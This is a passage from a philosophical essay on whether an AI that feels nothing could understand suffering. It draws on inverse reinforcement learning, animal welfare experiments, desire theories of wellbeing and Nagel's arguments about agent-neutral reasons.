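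They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated than these rivals, because a realistic account of human planning has to include a huge number of biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the perverse patient is still about as simple as the sensible one.

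Greater intelligence would not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing. We could test whether the patient presses the button out of mere habit by moving it or filling the pump with salt water. If she kept pressing the same spot on the wall, we would conclude that it was a habit. But if she looked for the button, and stopped pressing it when the pump held salt water, someone could still say that she has a more complicated habit.

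The complicated habit could itself be called a desire, in the behavioural sense of a disposition to act so as to bring something about, whatever the motive. A patient who finds her way to pain relief whatever the nurses do has a behavioural desire for relief, and an AI that can predict her actions can work out what that desire is. Counting such dispositions as desires makes the second step of the reply easy, but it raises the question of whether frustrating them is bad for anyone.

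Another, much more ordinary explanation for the presses is that the patient likes the drug. *Cannabidiol reduces oxycodone self-administration while preserving its analgesic efficacy*, published in January 2026, includes a similar experiment in rats. Over five days, ten rats with a nerve injury and eleven that had undergone only sham surgery could press a lever for oxycodone, a strong opioid. The two groups pressed about equally often, so an AI that saw only the presses could not have told which rats were injured.

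Comparing different drugs and injuries is more informative. Rodents normally prefer a sweet drink to one that contains a painkiller. *"Bedside-to-Bench" Behavioral Outcomes in Animal Models of Pain* reviews experiments in which rodents with inflammation drank more of the opioid fentanyl than before, while rodents with nerve damage, for which opioids don't work as well, did not. This is easy to explain if the animals with inflammation wanted relief and could tell they were getting it, and harder if they only liked fentanyl. The results would still fit a rodent that perversely sought relief despite hating it.

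### No zero and no common scale

Even if we know that the patient is averse to pain and chooses sensibly, her choices don't show whether she is badly off. As *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains, the probabilities in the formula depend only on the differences between the available actions. If we add 10 to both of the patient's rewards, pressing is worth +7 and waiting +2, and she still presses 92 percent of the time. But under the original numbers she is badly off even after a dose, while under the new ones her life is good whatever she does and she would just like it to be a bit better.

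Armstrong and Mindermann say this sort of ambiguity is unproblematic because it doesn't change how a person ranks their options. This is reasonable if an AI only has to choose between options on someone's behalf. But suffering is supposed to be bad, not just less good than something else. Kagan objected that a frustrated desire might be only a missing benefit, and we can't tell whether he is right in a particular case from a ranking that has no zero point between good and bad.

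The ambiguity is worse for behaviour that extends over time. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that behaviour determines the reward only up to a potential, which is a number Φ(s) attached to each situation. We add Φ(s) to the reward in the present situation and subtract the expected value of Φ in the next one, multiplied by the discount β that makes later rewards count for less. Over time, nearly all of these additions and subtractions cancel. The agent's behaviour stays the same because only the potential of the starting situation remains, and the agent can't change that.

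Suppose an hour of pain gives the patient −8, a painless hour gives her 0, β is 0.9, and pressing the button ends the pain from the next hour onwards. Pressing now gives her −8, and pressing an hour later gives her −8 + 0.9 × (−8) = −15.2, so pressing now is better by 7.2. If pain has a potential of 100 and painlessness a potential of 0, an hour of pain followed by more pain is worth −8 + 100 − 0.9 × 100 = 2, and an hour of pain followed by relief is worth −8 + 100 = 92. Every hour of pain is now worth more than a painless hour. But pressing now gives her 92, and pressing an hour later gives her 2 + 0.9 × 92 = 84.8, so pressing now is still better by 7.2.

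That reward function is very strange, because it makes the value of an hour of pain depend on what happens in the next hour. If we require rewards to depend only on the patient's situation at the time, then under certain conditions her behaviour determines them except for a constant added to them all, so we still can't tell where zero is.

Comparisons between people have a similar problem. Ben, in the next bed, also presses his button 92 percent of the time. We could give him the same rewards as the patient, −3 and −8, and the same σ of 2. Or we could give him −30 and −80 and a σ of 20, which would mean that he suffers ten times as much and is ten times as erratic. Both versions predict the same presses. If someone always takes the best action, we can multiply their rewards by any positive number without changing what they do. An AI with one dose left and two patients couldn't tell from their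 choices who needs it more.

Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility, and deal with it by adding an assumption. We might assume that people with similar nervous systems suffer similarly from similar injuries, or that everyone's strongest desire is equally strong. These assumptions can lead to different answers, which matters if the two patients are a human and a mouse.

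### Assumptions, testimony and biology

Despite their result, Armstrong and Mindermann think an AI could reach the same conclusions as people about what others want, if it started with the same assumptions. People constantly judge what others want and where they are being irrational, and these judgements often agree. People must therefore share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions.

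Even a fairly weak assumption about rationality can be useful. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, consider several people pursuing the same goal imperfectly. They suppose we know the most that each person might fall short of the best possible result. We can then rule out every reward function under which somebody would fall short by more than that. The more people we observe, the fewer reward functions remain. If the people's behaviour is varied enough, we can work out which reward functions are maximised by the behaviour that best achieves the goal, even if nobody comes close to behaving that way.

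A limit on the patient's incompetence would quickly rule out a fondness for pain, because someone who loved pain and pressed the button 92 percent of the time would be doing terribly. It would not rule out indifference. Kim and colleagues note that a reward function that is the same everywhere can never be ruled out this way, because nobody can do badly by it, so they need further conditions to exclude it. They fix the scale by making all the rewards add up to 1, but this is a convention and doesn't measure how much anyone cares. The limits on incompetence also have to be based on something other than the behaviour.

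People can also be wrong about the effects of what they do. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a person who repeatedly chooses between options that pay off at different rates, like slot machines. Suppose one machine pays out 80 percent of the time, but the person notices only three quarters of the wins. They will treat it exactly as an unbiased person would treat a machine that pays out 60 percent of the time. The paper proves that an observer who sees only the choices can't do better than guessing which person is which, however long they watch.

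They also prove that an observer who can interfere is better able to detect confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. The observer secretly makes an option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on it, but a person with a strong enough bias keeps choosing it. This doesn't work for every bias, and it can fail for a person who simply misses some of their wins. Doing the same to the hospital patient would mean withholding her painkiller to see what she does, which would be cruel. A real AI could often learn something just by checking the pump's records, since the theorem applies to an observer who never sees the payoffs.

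The easiest way to find out what she wants is to ask her. Speech is behaviour too, so in theory the perverse patient could say that she hates pain because she is as bad at describing her desires as she is at satisfying them. To use her answer, an AI has to assume that people mostly mean what they say, but it has an enormous amount of material in which people explain their own actions and one another's. *From Weights to Words* (2026) found that language models, when asked to explain a choice, reliably gave reasonable explanations that suited the subject. The models had learned from their training text what people tend to want. This helps because choices alone are hard to interpret when the options differ in thousands of ways.

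A reasonable explanation may still be wrong. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) cites studies from 2022 to 2024 in which language models were less accurate than humans at working out what people think and want, or failed when researchers altered the problems slightly. Those models are far behind the best current ones, so the results are weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do. The paper's own system instead uses an agent's movements to assign explicit probabilities to what the agent believes and desires.

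A superintelligence would probably learn to predict which explanation of a patient's behaviour other people would accept. It would then know as much about her desires as her doctors do, except that the doctors have also been in pain. They know from their own experience that people press buttons like hers because they hate pain, and they assume that she is similar, but an AI that feels nothing would have to rely on what they tell it.

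Biology provides some independent evidence, mainly from inside the body. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about behaviour alone, and an AI could also study nerves, brains and hormones, where a habit and an aversion may well look different. Evolutionary reasoning is less useful. In *Natural Behaviour Is Not Enough*, Marian Stamp Dawkins (2023) says that genes specify what an animal finds rewarding or punishing, and so guide it towards what is good for it. An animal that loved injury but was hopeless at getting injured therefore seems an unlikely product of evolution. But natural selection acts on what animals do, and such an animal would behave just like a normal one.

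### Making animals pay

Animals can't say what they want, so animal welfare scientists have had to find other ways to measure it. One is the consumer demand test, in which an animal must work or give something up to get what it wants or avoid what it doesn't. *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment* explains that when animals must work harder or give up more, they keep seeking necessities but soon cut back on luxuries. Dawkins describes heifers that learned to push a panel with their noses for the chance to lie down for 15 minutes. To repeat the test, the researchers had to make the heifers stand up again, which may have made lying down less attractive.

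*Individual differences in rat sensitivity to CO2* (Améndola, Ratuski and Weary, 2021) measured how much rats dislike carbon dioxide. People who inhale it report fear, breathlessness and panic. The researchers connected two cages, one above the other, with a tube and trained rats to climb down and eat 20 pieces of sweet cereal in the lower cage. As soon as a rat began to eat, carbon dioxide flowed in and its concentration gradually rose. The rat could leave at any time, but it then lost the rest of the cereal. The concentration at which it left showed how much gas it would put up with for the food.

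Twelve rats took part, though not all of them learned the task well enough to be tested at every age. The researchers also ran trials with ordinary air. If a rat left one of these trials before five minutes without finishing the cereal, they discarded its previous result with carbon dioxide and trained it again. In earlier experiments of this kind, rats had left at carbon dioxide concentrations between 11 and 19 percent. The rats in this experiment tolerated more gas when they were older and after repeated exposure. Some rats consistently left earlier than others.

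A rat that abandons its favourite food is probably not just following a fixed reflex. Hermit crabs illustrate the difference. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* describes experiments in which researchers gave crabs gradually increasing electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs first flinched at the same voltage in every shell, but they abandoned a less preferred shell at a lower voltage than a good one. *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (Gibbons, Versace and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar trade-off in bees. When all the feeders held equally sweet sugar solution, heating half of them to 55 °C reduced those feeders' share of the bees' feeding from 50 to 30 percent. The bees tolerated the heat more when the unheated feeders held a weaker solution. Gibbons and colleagues say that this is consistent with a capacity for pain but does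 not prove it.

Animal studies can also help with the missing zero between frustration and merely missing out on a bonus. Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, gave 16 mink access to seven compartments through doors weighted with up to 1.25 kilograms. The mink worked hardest to reach a pool of water. When the researchers shut 14 of them out of the pool for a day, the stress hormone cortisol in their urine rose by 33.8 percent. It rose by 50.0 percent when they had no food, and did not rise when they lost an extra nest or an empty compartment. The researchers conclude that mink on fur farms may suffer from frustration. A stress response would be surprising if the mink had merely missed a bonus. But cortisol also rises with physical activity, and the mink that were most active without the pool tended to have the largest increases.

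Demand tests also have limits. *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare* warns that animals in bare cages may enjoy pressing a lever for its own sake, and that there are still few robust rankings of what animals want.

Comparing one animal with another is harder still. A rat that leaves the carbon dioxide early might be unusually averse to the gas, or it might not care much for cereal. Améndola and colleagues tested the second possibility by hiding cereal under sand and recording how long 11 of the rats searched and how much they ate. Neither measure predicted how soon a rat would flee from the gas, so differences in appetite probably don't explain why some rats left sooner than others. But a rat that digs for longer may want the cereal more, or it may mind digging less.

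## Does a frustrated desire matter if nothing is felt?

An AI could learn a lot about what people and animals are trying to get or avoid and still not know what is bad about their failing. When the woman's migraine goes on, her desire for it to stop is frustrated, and she also feels terrible. If only felt frustration is bad, an AI without feelings has the same problem it had with hedonism. If unfelt frustration is bad too, the AI may be able to understand it as well as anyone. But then many more things may count as harmed, including companies and perhaps the AI itself.

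Many philosophers accept that an unfelt frustration can be bad for someone who has feelings at other times. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, imagine a person whose desires are satisfied during a deep, unconscious sleep, and who might naturally say on waking that their life had improved overnight. By the same reasoning, a novelist's life gets worse when the only copy of their manuscript burns, even if they are asleep in another city.

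People disagree much more about whether a frustrated desire can be bad for something that never feels anything. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, some respondents thought that having goals or preferences might be enough for things to go well or badly for an artificial system. Others thought the system would need experience, but they said very little about why goals or preferences wouldn't be enough.

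The optimist's argument does not require that unfeeling things can be harmed, since the woman with the migraine can feel. But if her frustrated desire matters only because she can feel, an AI could not understand why the frustration is bad without knowing what feeling contributes.

### The last slice of pizza

Suppose one slice of pizza is left. You would love to eat it, but you don't want to be the person who takes the last slice, so you leave it. In one sense you did what you wanted, but you also made a small sacrifice.

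Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, takes this example from Heathwood, who, like Sumner, distinguishes two senses of "desire". You had a behavioural desire to leave the slice, because you were disposed to leave it, whatever your motive. You had an attitudinal desire to eat it, because you found the prospect attractive. President George H. W. Bush had the attitudinal sense in mind in 1990 when, after giving in to some of the Democrats' demands, he said that he "didn't want to" but felt he had to, in order to reduce the deficit. If all desires were behavioural, his remark would make no sense, because nobody could choose to do something they didn't want to do.

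Sumner and Heathwood conclude that only attitudinal desires affect how well a person's life goes. If behavioural desires counted, it would be very hard to sacrifice your own interests for a principle, because acting on the principle would be what you most wanted.

The distinction makes it harder for an AI to infer desires from choices. A polite guest who loves pizza and a guest who hates it will both leave the last slice, but only the one who loves it misses out. The AI could still tell them apart by seeing what they do when there are two slices left, or by noticing who keeps looking at the box. But it would have to look for what each guest finds attractive, not just what each is disposed to do.

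Mogensen uses the distinction to criticise an argument that Kagan and Bradford have both given. They argue that satisfying desires is good for whoever has them, and that desires don't have to be conscious, since you can want to visit the Seychelles for years and hardly ever think about it. They conclude that something with no consciousness at all could be benefited or harmed. Mogensen thinks this equivocates between the two senses of "desire". Behavioural desires probably don't require consciousness, but satisfying them doesn't make a life go better. Satisfying attitudinal desires might, but it is far less obvious that something without consciousness could have any.

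The desire-based reply about AI could make the same mistake of conflating two kinds of desire. It is easy to believe that an AI could understand a disposition to act, and that it is bad when a person doesn't get what they long for, but the disposition and the longing may be different kinds of desire.

### Robots and corporations

Kagan thinks a frustrated desire can matter even if nothing is felt. He asks you to imagine that you are a scientist from Earth on a distant planet of robots. They make art, have friends and raise families, but according to our best science they have no conscious experience. You catch a small robot to cut it open and see how it works. Its mother runs up and begs you to let it go, angrily insisting that you have no right to treat her child as a mere thing.

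Kagan has no doubt that killing the child would be wrong. He thinks it would be wrong because the robots are agents, with preferences about their own lives that guide what they do. He takes these preferences to be dispositions to bring about certain states of affairs, given what the agent believes, so they are behavioural desires. If he is right, an AI could understand everything that matters about the robots by representing their beliefs and goals. The AI would have no reason to pity a thermostat, because a thermostat presumably has no preferences about its own life.

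Uriah Kriegel has the opposite reaction to the story. Shepherd (2024), in *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies*, quotes his complaint that Kagan has filled the story with words like "desperately" and "angry", which make us imagine feelings that the robots don't have. Kriegel thinks it is confused to suppose you could harm a collection of metal plates by rearranging them.

Mogensen agrees with Kagan that destroying the child would be wrong, but disagrees about why. Corporations also seem to have behavioural desires. They pursue aims and change their plans when something isn't working, and some philosophers argue that these aims belong to the corporation itself and not to its employees. Yet breaking up a corporation doesn't horrify us the way cutting up the small robot does. "We do not feel sympathy for Samsung," he writes. He thinks we respond to the robots because they seem to have emotions,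 which corporations lack.

An AI that treated all frustrated behavioural desires as bad might have to weigh a company's failed takeover against the woman's migraine. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini try to avoid this by denying that corporations have desires. They compare a corporation to a marionette, which has no mental states, however lifelike its movements, because the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement cause it. Similarly, if Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer has to file the papers, and does so because of beliefs about what Microsoft is doing. But this test implies, implausibly, that Microsoft would come closer to having desires if it replaced its lawyers with simple software that had no beliefs about Microsoft.

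Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also try to explain attraction without mentioning feelings or emotions. Their main examples are AI agents that use a language model to make plans and keep a written record of their memories and goals. In a 2023 experiment, one such agent had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party in a simulated town, so it invited the other residents and asked what they would like to do at the party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent is genuinely attracted to something if it came to desire that thing through ordinary reasoning about how to achieve its basic goals. Addictions and habits would not count, because they arise in other ways.

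An AI could represent this sort of attraction, but the account doesn't explain the pizza case well. A guest who leaves the last slice is neither addicted nor acting out of habit. If being polite is one of the guest's basic goals, leaving the slice follows from that goal by ordinary reasoning. The guest would then have got what they were most attracted to, and we couldn't explain why leaving the slice was a sacrifice.

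### Emotions that nobody feels

The obvious addition to a behavioural desire is a feeling. Eden Lin has argued that an attitudinal desire is partly a feeling about what you want. If so, only conscious beings can have such desires. That explains why we don't pity Samsung, but it also means that Kagan's robots can't be harmed. An AI without feelings would then lack part of what makes up the woman's aversion to her migraine.

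Mogensen accepts that attitudinal desires involve emotion, or something like it, but denies that emotions must be felt. He thinks that desiring something in this sense means having a positive emotional response to it, or at least being disposed to have one. Aversion involves a negative response. Psychologists often classify such responses by their valence (how positive or negative they are) and their level of arousal. If a response can have valence and arousal without being conscious, there can be attitudinal desires that nobody feels.

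A driver whose car is out of control might concentrate so hard on not crashing that they don't notice their terror. They might realise how frightened they were only when the car stops and they see how deeply their fingernails have dug into the steering wheel. Jesse Prinz defends a theory on which fear registers changes in the body, such as a racing heart, and thereby tracks danger. Neither registering these changes nor tracking danger seems to require consciousness. But the driver may well have felt terrified throughout without attending to the feeling.

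#### Hidden smiles and a lemon-lime drink

In experiments that Mogensen cites, people could not report any feeling even when asked. In *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) had 39 students rate their thirst and then judge whether faces on a screen were male or female. The visible faces had neutral expressions. Just before each one, the computer showed another face for 16 milliseconds, too briefly to notice. After some trials with neutral hidden faces, the students were shown eight hidden faces that were all happy, all neutral or all angry.

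The students then rated their mood and arousal, and poured themselves as much of a lemon-lime drink as they liked. Half did these tasks in the opposite order. The researchers secretly weighed how much each student poured and drank. Thirsty students poured and drank more after hidden smiles and less after hidden angry faces, but their reported feelings did not change. When later tested on whether they could recognise the hidden faces, the students were right 51.6 percent of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. In another experiment, students tasted a fixed amount of the drink. Hidden smiles made the thirsty ones willing to pay more for it, but their answers to a 20-adjective mood questionnaire again showed no change.

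There is some evidence that the smiles caused an emotional reaction and did not just make the students think of something pleasant. If they had only done the latter, pleasant words should have had a similar effect. *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words on Consumption-Related Behavior* (Winkielman and Gogolushko, 2018) compared emotional faces with words in an experiment with 50 students. The faces again changed how much people consumed in the expected direction, whether shown for 10 or 200 milliseconds, while words tended to have the opposite effect.

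The reaction may still have been conscious. *Affective realism*, an online note to Lisa Feldman Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*, calls "unconscious affect" a misnomer because people feel the affect and are unaware only of where it comes from and what it does to them. Other critics suggest that the students' feelings changed too slightly or too briefly for them to notice. Winkielman and colleagues also found no effect when they repeated the procedure with the same students and the opposite expressions, perhaps because the students had got used to the faces. And the students were all conscious people, so even if they had an emotion they couldn't feel, something that never feels anything might be unable to have one.

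#### Would an unfelt emotion matter?

Mogensen admits it is hard to believe that a hidden smile made any difference to how well a student's life was going. But he points out that the reaction was very weak, and any harm or benefit might be too small to recognise. Strong unconscious terror would be a better test, but no experimenter has induced it in people. He therefore relies on Kagan's robots, but warns that we may be unable to imagine their emotions without imagining feelings. His case depends heavily on an intuition that Kriegel doesn't share. Mogensen asks only for modest confidence that unfelt emotions are possible and would matter. He is much more confident that something without any emotion cannot benefit from getting what it wants.

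If Mogensen is right, an AI that feels nothing could understand the relevant kind of desire. It would have to recognise emotional states as well as goals, and biologists already try to do this in animals that may not be conscious. He describes experiments in which a shadow like that of an approaching predator passed over fruit flies. The more often it passed, the more the flies moved and hopped, and they took tens of seconds to calm down. The shadow also affected whether hungry flies stayed at their food or returned to it. In another experiment, the anti-anxiety drug diazepam made flies more willing to explore open spaces they normally avoid. An AI could look for similar patterns in the woman with the migraine.

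The AI would also have to know what makes an emotion negative, which nobody has settled. If a negative emotion is one that feels bad, the AI, which feels nothing, has the same problem as before. Mogensen rejects that theory because people seem to enjoy the fear they feel at horror films, so an emotion may be negative and still pleasant to feel. But he has no alternative theory and leaves the question to researchers who study emotion.

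### Vulcans

Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, argues that consciousness matters for moral status but emotion isn't necessary. He describes "philosophical Vulcans", a more extreme version of the unemotional aliens in *Star Trek*. They see, think and act consciously, but they never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. A Vulcan might spend its life on science because it judges science to be important, even though its discoveries give it no joy.

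Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour on a drive, and wrong to kill five Vulcans to save one ordinary human. But he would save one conscious human rather than five human-like zombies, which have no consciousness. He is unsure whether to save a planet of zombies or one conscious chicken, though in practice he would save the zombies in case he is wrong about them.

Chalmers also argues from the case of people who have only very faint feelings. If they matter as much as everyone else, it would be strange if losing the last trace of feeling made a huge moral difference. If they matter much less, then calm people in general matter less than excitable ones, and he finds that monstrous too.

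If frustrated desires are bad for Vulcans, attitudinal desires aren't the only ones that count. Some philosophers reply that a being without emotions would not want anything. Chalmers answers that neuroscientists distinguish the brain's systems for wanting and liking, and argue that either can operate without the other. He suggests that a desire can come from judging something important, and that in a conscious being such desires matter about as much as emotional ones. He offers the "speculative" explanation that consciousness makes the difference because things can be meaningful only to a conscious being.

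*Once More, Without Feeling* (Mogensen, 2025) gives a different reason not to kill a being like this. We have duties to help others and duties to respect their authority over their own lives. A being that reasons well about how to live may be owed respect even if nothing can be good or bad for it. Mogensen thinks something can be good for you only if it moves you emotionally, so nothing can be good for a being without emotions. He imagines Stan, a lawyer who loves the noise of the city but sincerely believes he would be better off in a small town near his family. Whenever Stan visits the town, he is glum and has trouble getting out of bed. Mogensen thinks Stan is wrong about what is good for him, so judging that something is good for you is not enough to make it so.

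If that is right, killing a Vulcan may be very wrong without being bad for the Vulcan, and the example does not support the desire view. Even if failed research is bad for the Vulcan, the Vulcan doesn't suffer. A desire theorist who thinks the migraine is bad in the same way as the failed research has to explain why suffering seems so much more urgent. The woman's aversion may just be stronger than most desires, but many people will think the research and the migraine differ in kind.

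Shepherd argues against Chalmers that if Vulcans matter because they have plans and values, zombies should matter too, since they can have the same ones. It isn't clear why a Vulcan's consciousness would make a difference when none of it feels good or bad. Shepherd considers the idea that consciousness puts a being in direct contact with things of value, but thinks that knowing about those things might be just as good, and a zombie could know about them.

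Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a similar argument. They imagine giving a zombie a single unchanging experience of a plain white field. If its frustrated desires were not bad for it before, it is hard to see why they would be now. Chalmers could answer that a white field is not enough and that the zombie would have to think consciously. Lin has an easier answer, because the white field is unrelated to the zombie's desires and doesn't change how it feels about them.

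The table shows whose frustrated desires would be bad for them on each of these philosophers' views. The last column gives what an AI would have to recognise, besides the fact that the desired thing had not come about, to know that such a desire was frustrated.

| | A company that fails | Kagan's robot | A Vulcan whose research fails | What the AI would have to recognise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kagan | Apparently yes | Yes | Yes | Beliefs, and preferences about one's own life |
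| Mogensen | No | Yes | No | Emotional responses, felt or unfelt |
| Lin | No | No | No | Felt attraction or aversion |
| Chalmers | Probably not | Probably not | Yes | Goals, and whether the being is conscious |

On Chalmers's view, the AI could check whether the woman is conscious and then work out what she wants, without knowing what it is like to feel bad. But unless it was conscious itself, it would be using consciousness as a test that somebody else had given it, and it might apply the test perfectly without understanding why being conscious matters.

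### Is feeling really special?

In *Ethics without sentience*, Kammerer (2022) rejects the test altogether. Of these positions, his is closest to the desire-based reply about AI, since he too suggests that pain is bad because it frustrates a desire.

Kammerer assumes materialism, the view that the mind is entirely physical. But consciousness doesn't seem physical when we examine our own experience, so he concludes that it either doesn't exist or is very different from how it seems. If it doesn't exist, it can't be what makes suffering bad. He also has two arguments against giving it a special moral role if it exists but isn't what it seems.

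There may often be no fact about whether an animal is conscious. Suppose human consciousness consists in the brain making information widely available to its systems. Rabbits' brains do something similar in some ways and different in others. Kammerer thinks no fact settles whether this is similar enough to count as consciousness, so we would have to decide how to use the word "conscious". How much a rabbit matters shouldn't depend on how we choose to use a word.

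Kammerer's other argument is about how we know that pain is bad. He thinks that if looking inward misleads us so badly about what pain is, we shouldn't rely on it to judge whether pain is bad, even though the answer seems obvious when we pay attention to our own pain.

Kammerer thinks desires avoid both problems because we can define them by what they do. They also come in degrees. A bacterium may value something in the most basic way, while a person can care about something and want to go on caring about it, and that kind of desire matters more. If he is right, an AI without feelings is at no disadvantage, because it lacks only a kind of evidence that the rest of us should stop trusting.

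But he also warns that giving up this evidence has a drawback. We cared about an animal's pain partly because of what we thought we knew from our own. An AI that never had that reason would need another one for thinking that frustrated desires are bad. Kammerer says that when a creature desires something, that thing starts to matter to it. This is plausible if "matter" means what it means for the woman with the migraine. But if it means only that the creature pursues the thing, then the things a company like Samsung pursues matter to it in the same sense.

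Dung, in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, defends the more common view that consciousness matters morally, though he allows that other things may matter too. He points out that we give patients anaesthetics because an operation would be much worse if they felt it. But this doesn't count against the desire view, because the anaesthetic presumably also prevents patients from being averse to what the surgeon is doing.

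Dung has better replies to Kammerer's arguments. In the argument about rabbits, Kammerer assumes that our idea of consciousness tells us little about what consciousness really is. Dung thinks a materialist can reject this. Our idea may include, for example, the fact that a being that reports seeing an object is usually conscious of it, and such facts could help settle which animals are conscious. Some cases would still be unclear, but if materialism is true, there are also unclear cases of having preferences. There are unclear cases in morality too. You may be obliged to give $10 a month to charity but not a million, yet there is no exact cent at which the obligation ends.

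Dung argues that we can be wrong about what pain is made of and still be right that it is bad. He borrows Luke Muehlhauser's idea that when your foot hurts, you judge roughly, "Whatever this is, this is really bad". That judgement leaves open whether pain is physical, so discovering that it is gives us no reason to doubt the judgement. In *Sentientism Still Under Threat*, Kammerer replies that Dung's defence is flawed and that the special importance of consciousness is still very much in doubt.

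Muehlhauser's sentence would be little use to an AI that feels nothing, because the AI would have no feeling for "this" to refer to. It could study the brains of people whose feet hurt, work out what state they are talking about, and take their word that the state is bad.

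## Does one being's desire give every other being a reason?

Suppose the AI has correctly identified the woman's aversion to her migraine, and that this aversion is what makes the migraine bad for her. She then has a reason to get rid of it, but it doesn't follow that anyone else does. The desire-based reply works only if even a machine that has never met her and wants nothing for her has such a reason. Much of the debate about these agent-neutral reasons goes back to Thomas Nagel. He first argued that every personal reason is matched by a reason for everyone else, but later decided that this is true of pain and not of most desires.

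### Nagel's first argument

In his 1970 book *The Possibility of Altruism*, Nagel argued that for every agent-relative reason there is a corresponding agent-neutral one. For example, he argued that if everyone has a reason to promote their own happiness, then everyone also has a reason to promote anyone's.

Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, sets out the argument through the example of a man tormenting a stranger. The stranger asks, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" The man imagines it and finds that he would resent the treatment as well as dislike it. To resent it is to think that the victim's dislike is itself a reason for the tormentor to stop. Since the man would be a stranger to his imagined tormentor, he already believes that one person's dislike can give a stranger a reason, and he must admit that he has such a reason now. Nagel thought the man could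 avoid this conclusion only by refusing to see himself as one person among others who are equally real.

The argument would suit the optimist very well, because it covers anything a person has a reason to want. An AI that never resented anything could escape it at the first step, however. (R. M. Hare tried to reach a similar conclusion from the logic of moral language, which would close that escape if it worked.)

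Nagel eventually gave up the argument. Thomas (2026), in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, attributes this to a 1974 critique by Nicholas Sturgeon. Korsgaard thinks Nagel was worried about how people could live with the conclusion. Bernard Williams had complained that utilitarianism leaves people no room for the commitments that make them who they are and give them reasons to care about their own lives. A project can matter more to someone than anything else without their supposing that it is the most important thing in the world. Nagel retreated gradually. In a postscript to the book, he still said that every personal reason has an impersonal counterpart, but he allowed the personal one some independent force. By 1979 he no longer thought that every personal reason had a counterpart.

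Powell, in *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism*, argues that any argument of this kind must fail. Thomas tries to repair the argument. He imagines an impersonal, omniscient being that controls the actions of two people, A and B, and knows exactly what it is like to be each of them. It has no reason to make A serve A's interests rather than B's. Suppose the being then finds itself inside A's mind. Thomas thinks it learns nothing new by discovering "I am A", because it already knew that A feels like A and that B feels like B. If so, it still has no reason to favour A, and the fact that a pain is *mine* can't be what gives me a reason to relieve it.

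An AI with no interests of its own would resemble this being, except that it wouldn't know what anything is like. But Thomas says only that the being lacks a reason to favour anyone, which is different from having a reason to promote everyone's interests equally. It could be perfectly impartial between A and B by helping neither. The argument may show that if A's pain gives A a reason, it gives everyone a reason, but it can't show an observer who starts with no reasons that any exist.

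### The patient in the next bed

Nagel's later argument, in *The Limits of Objectivity* (1979), appeals to how bad pain is and does not accuse anyone of inconsistency. He imagines that you are in hospital with severe burns and the patient in the next bed is groaning. You understand how your pain gives you a reason to take a painkiller and how his gives him one, but you ask how his pain can give *you* a reason to want him to have one. Nagel calls this question crazy in a distinctively philosophical way. He answers that "pain is awful", and that the other patient's pain is just as awful as yours. If there were only one dose and a stranger's pain were much worse than yours, you should give it to the stranger.

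He considers three possibilities: pain is not bad at all, it is bad only for the person who has it, or it is simply bad. He takes the second to be the serious rival to the third, but thinks it has a very peculiar consequence. You would have to believe that you have a reason to take an aspirin for your headache, but that there is no reason for you to *have* an aspirin. Looking at the world from outside, you would see billions of people, each with good reason to pursue something that has value only to them.

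Nagel admits that someone could accept this without contradicting themselves. He cites David Hume's example of a person who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched. Nagel thinks this person is unreasonable, even though he may have made no logical or factual error. An AI could therefore be flawless at logic and prediction and still ignore the burned patient. It would be unreasonable in Nagel's sense, but Bostrom's definition of intelligence doesn't require that kind of reasonableness.

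If Nagel is right, though, his conclusion fully supports the optimist. He says you have a reason to want someone else's headache to stop, whatever your own values are. The reason applies to anyone who can view the world objectively, and a superintelligence presumably could.

Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, thinks Nagel concludes much too quickly that the awfulness of pain is agent-neutral. The fact that everyone's pain is equally awful doesn't show this. If two people have equally large debts, that doesn't give either of them a reason to pay off the other's. Similarly, your neighbour's burns could be as awful for him as yours are for you, and each of you could still have a reason to relieve only your own. Carlson says Nagel needs some further ground for thinking that the awfulness is agent-neutral and doesn't provide one.

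Nagel (1986), in *The view from nowhere*, offers a possible argument that one being's desire for its pain to stop gives every other being a reason to stop it. When you want a pain to stop, your desire is only about the pain. You don't need to think of it as yours, and a creature with no idea of itself as distinct from others would still find it bad. So Nagel thinks that when you consider the pain from outside, the natural judgement is that it ought not to go on, whoever is having it. But a newborn baby has no idea of itself either, and it wants milk. We wouldn't infer that the milk is good impersonally, rather than just good for the baby. Something can be good or bad only for you even if you can't think of it that way.

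Rachels (2002), in *Nagelian arguments against egoism*, examines several arguments of this sort and finds that all but one "fail utterly". The exception is an argument from introspection. When I attend to my own pain, I seem to find a reason to end it that doesn't depend on the pain being mine. Rachels thinks this gives some grounds for rejecting egoism.

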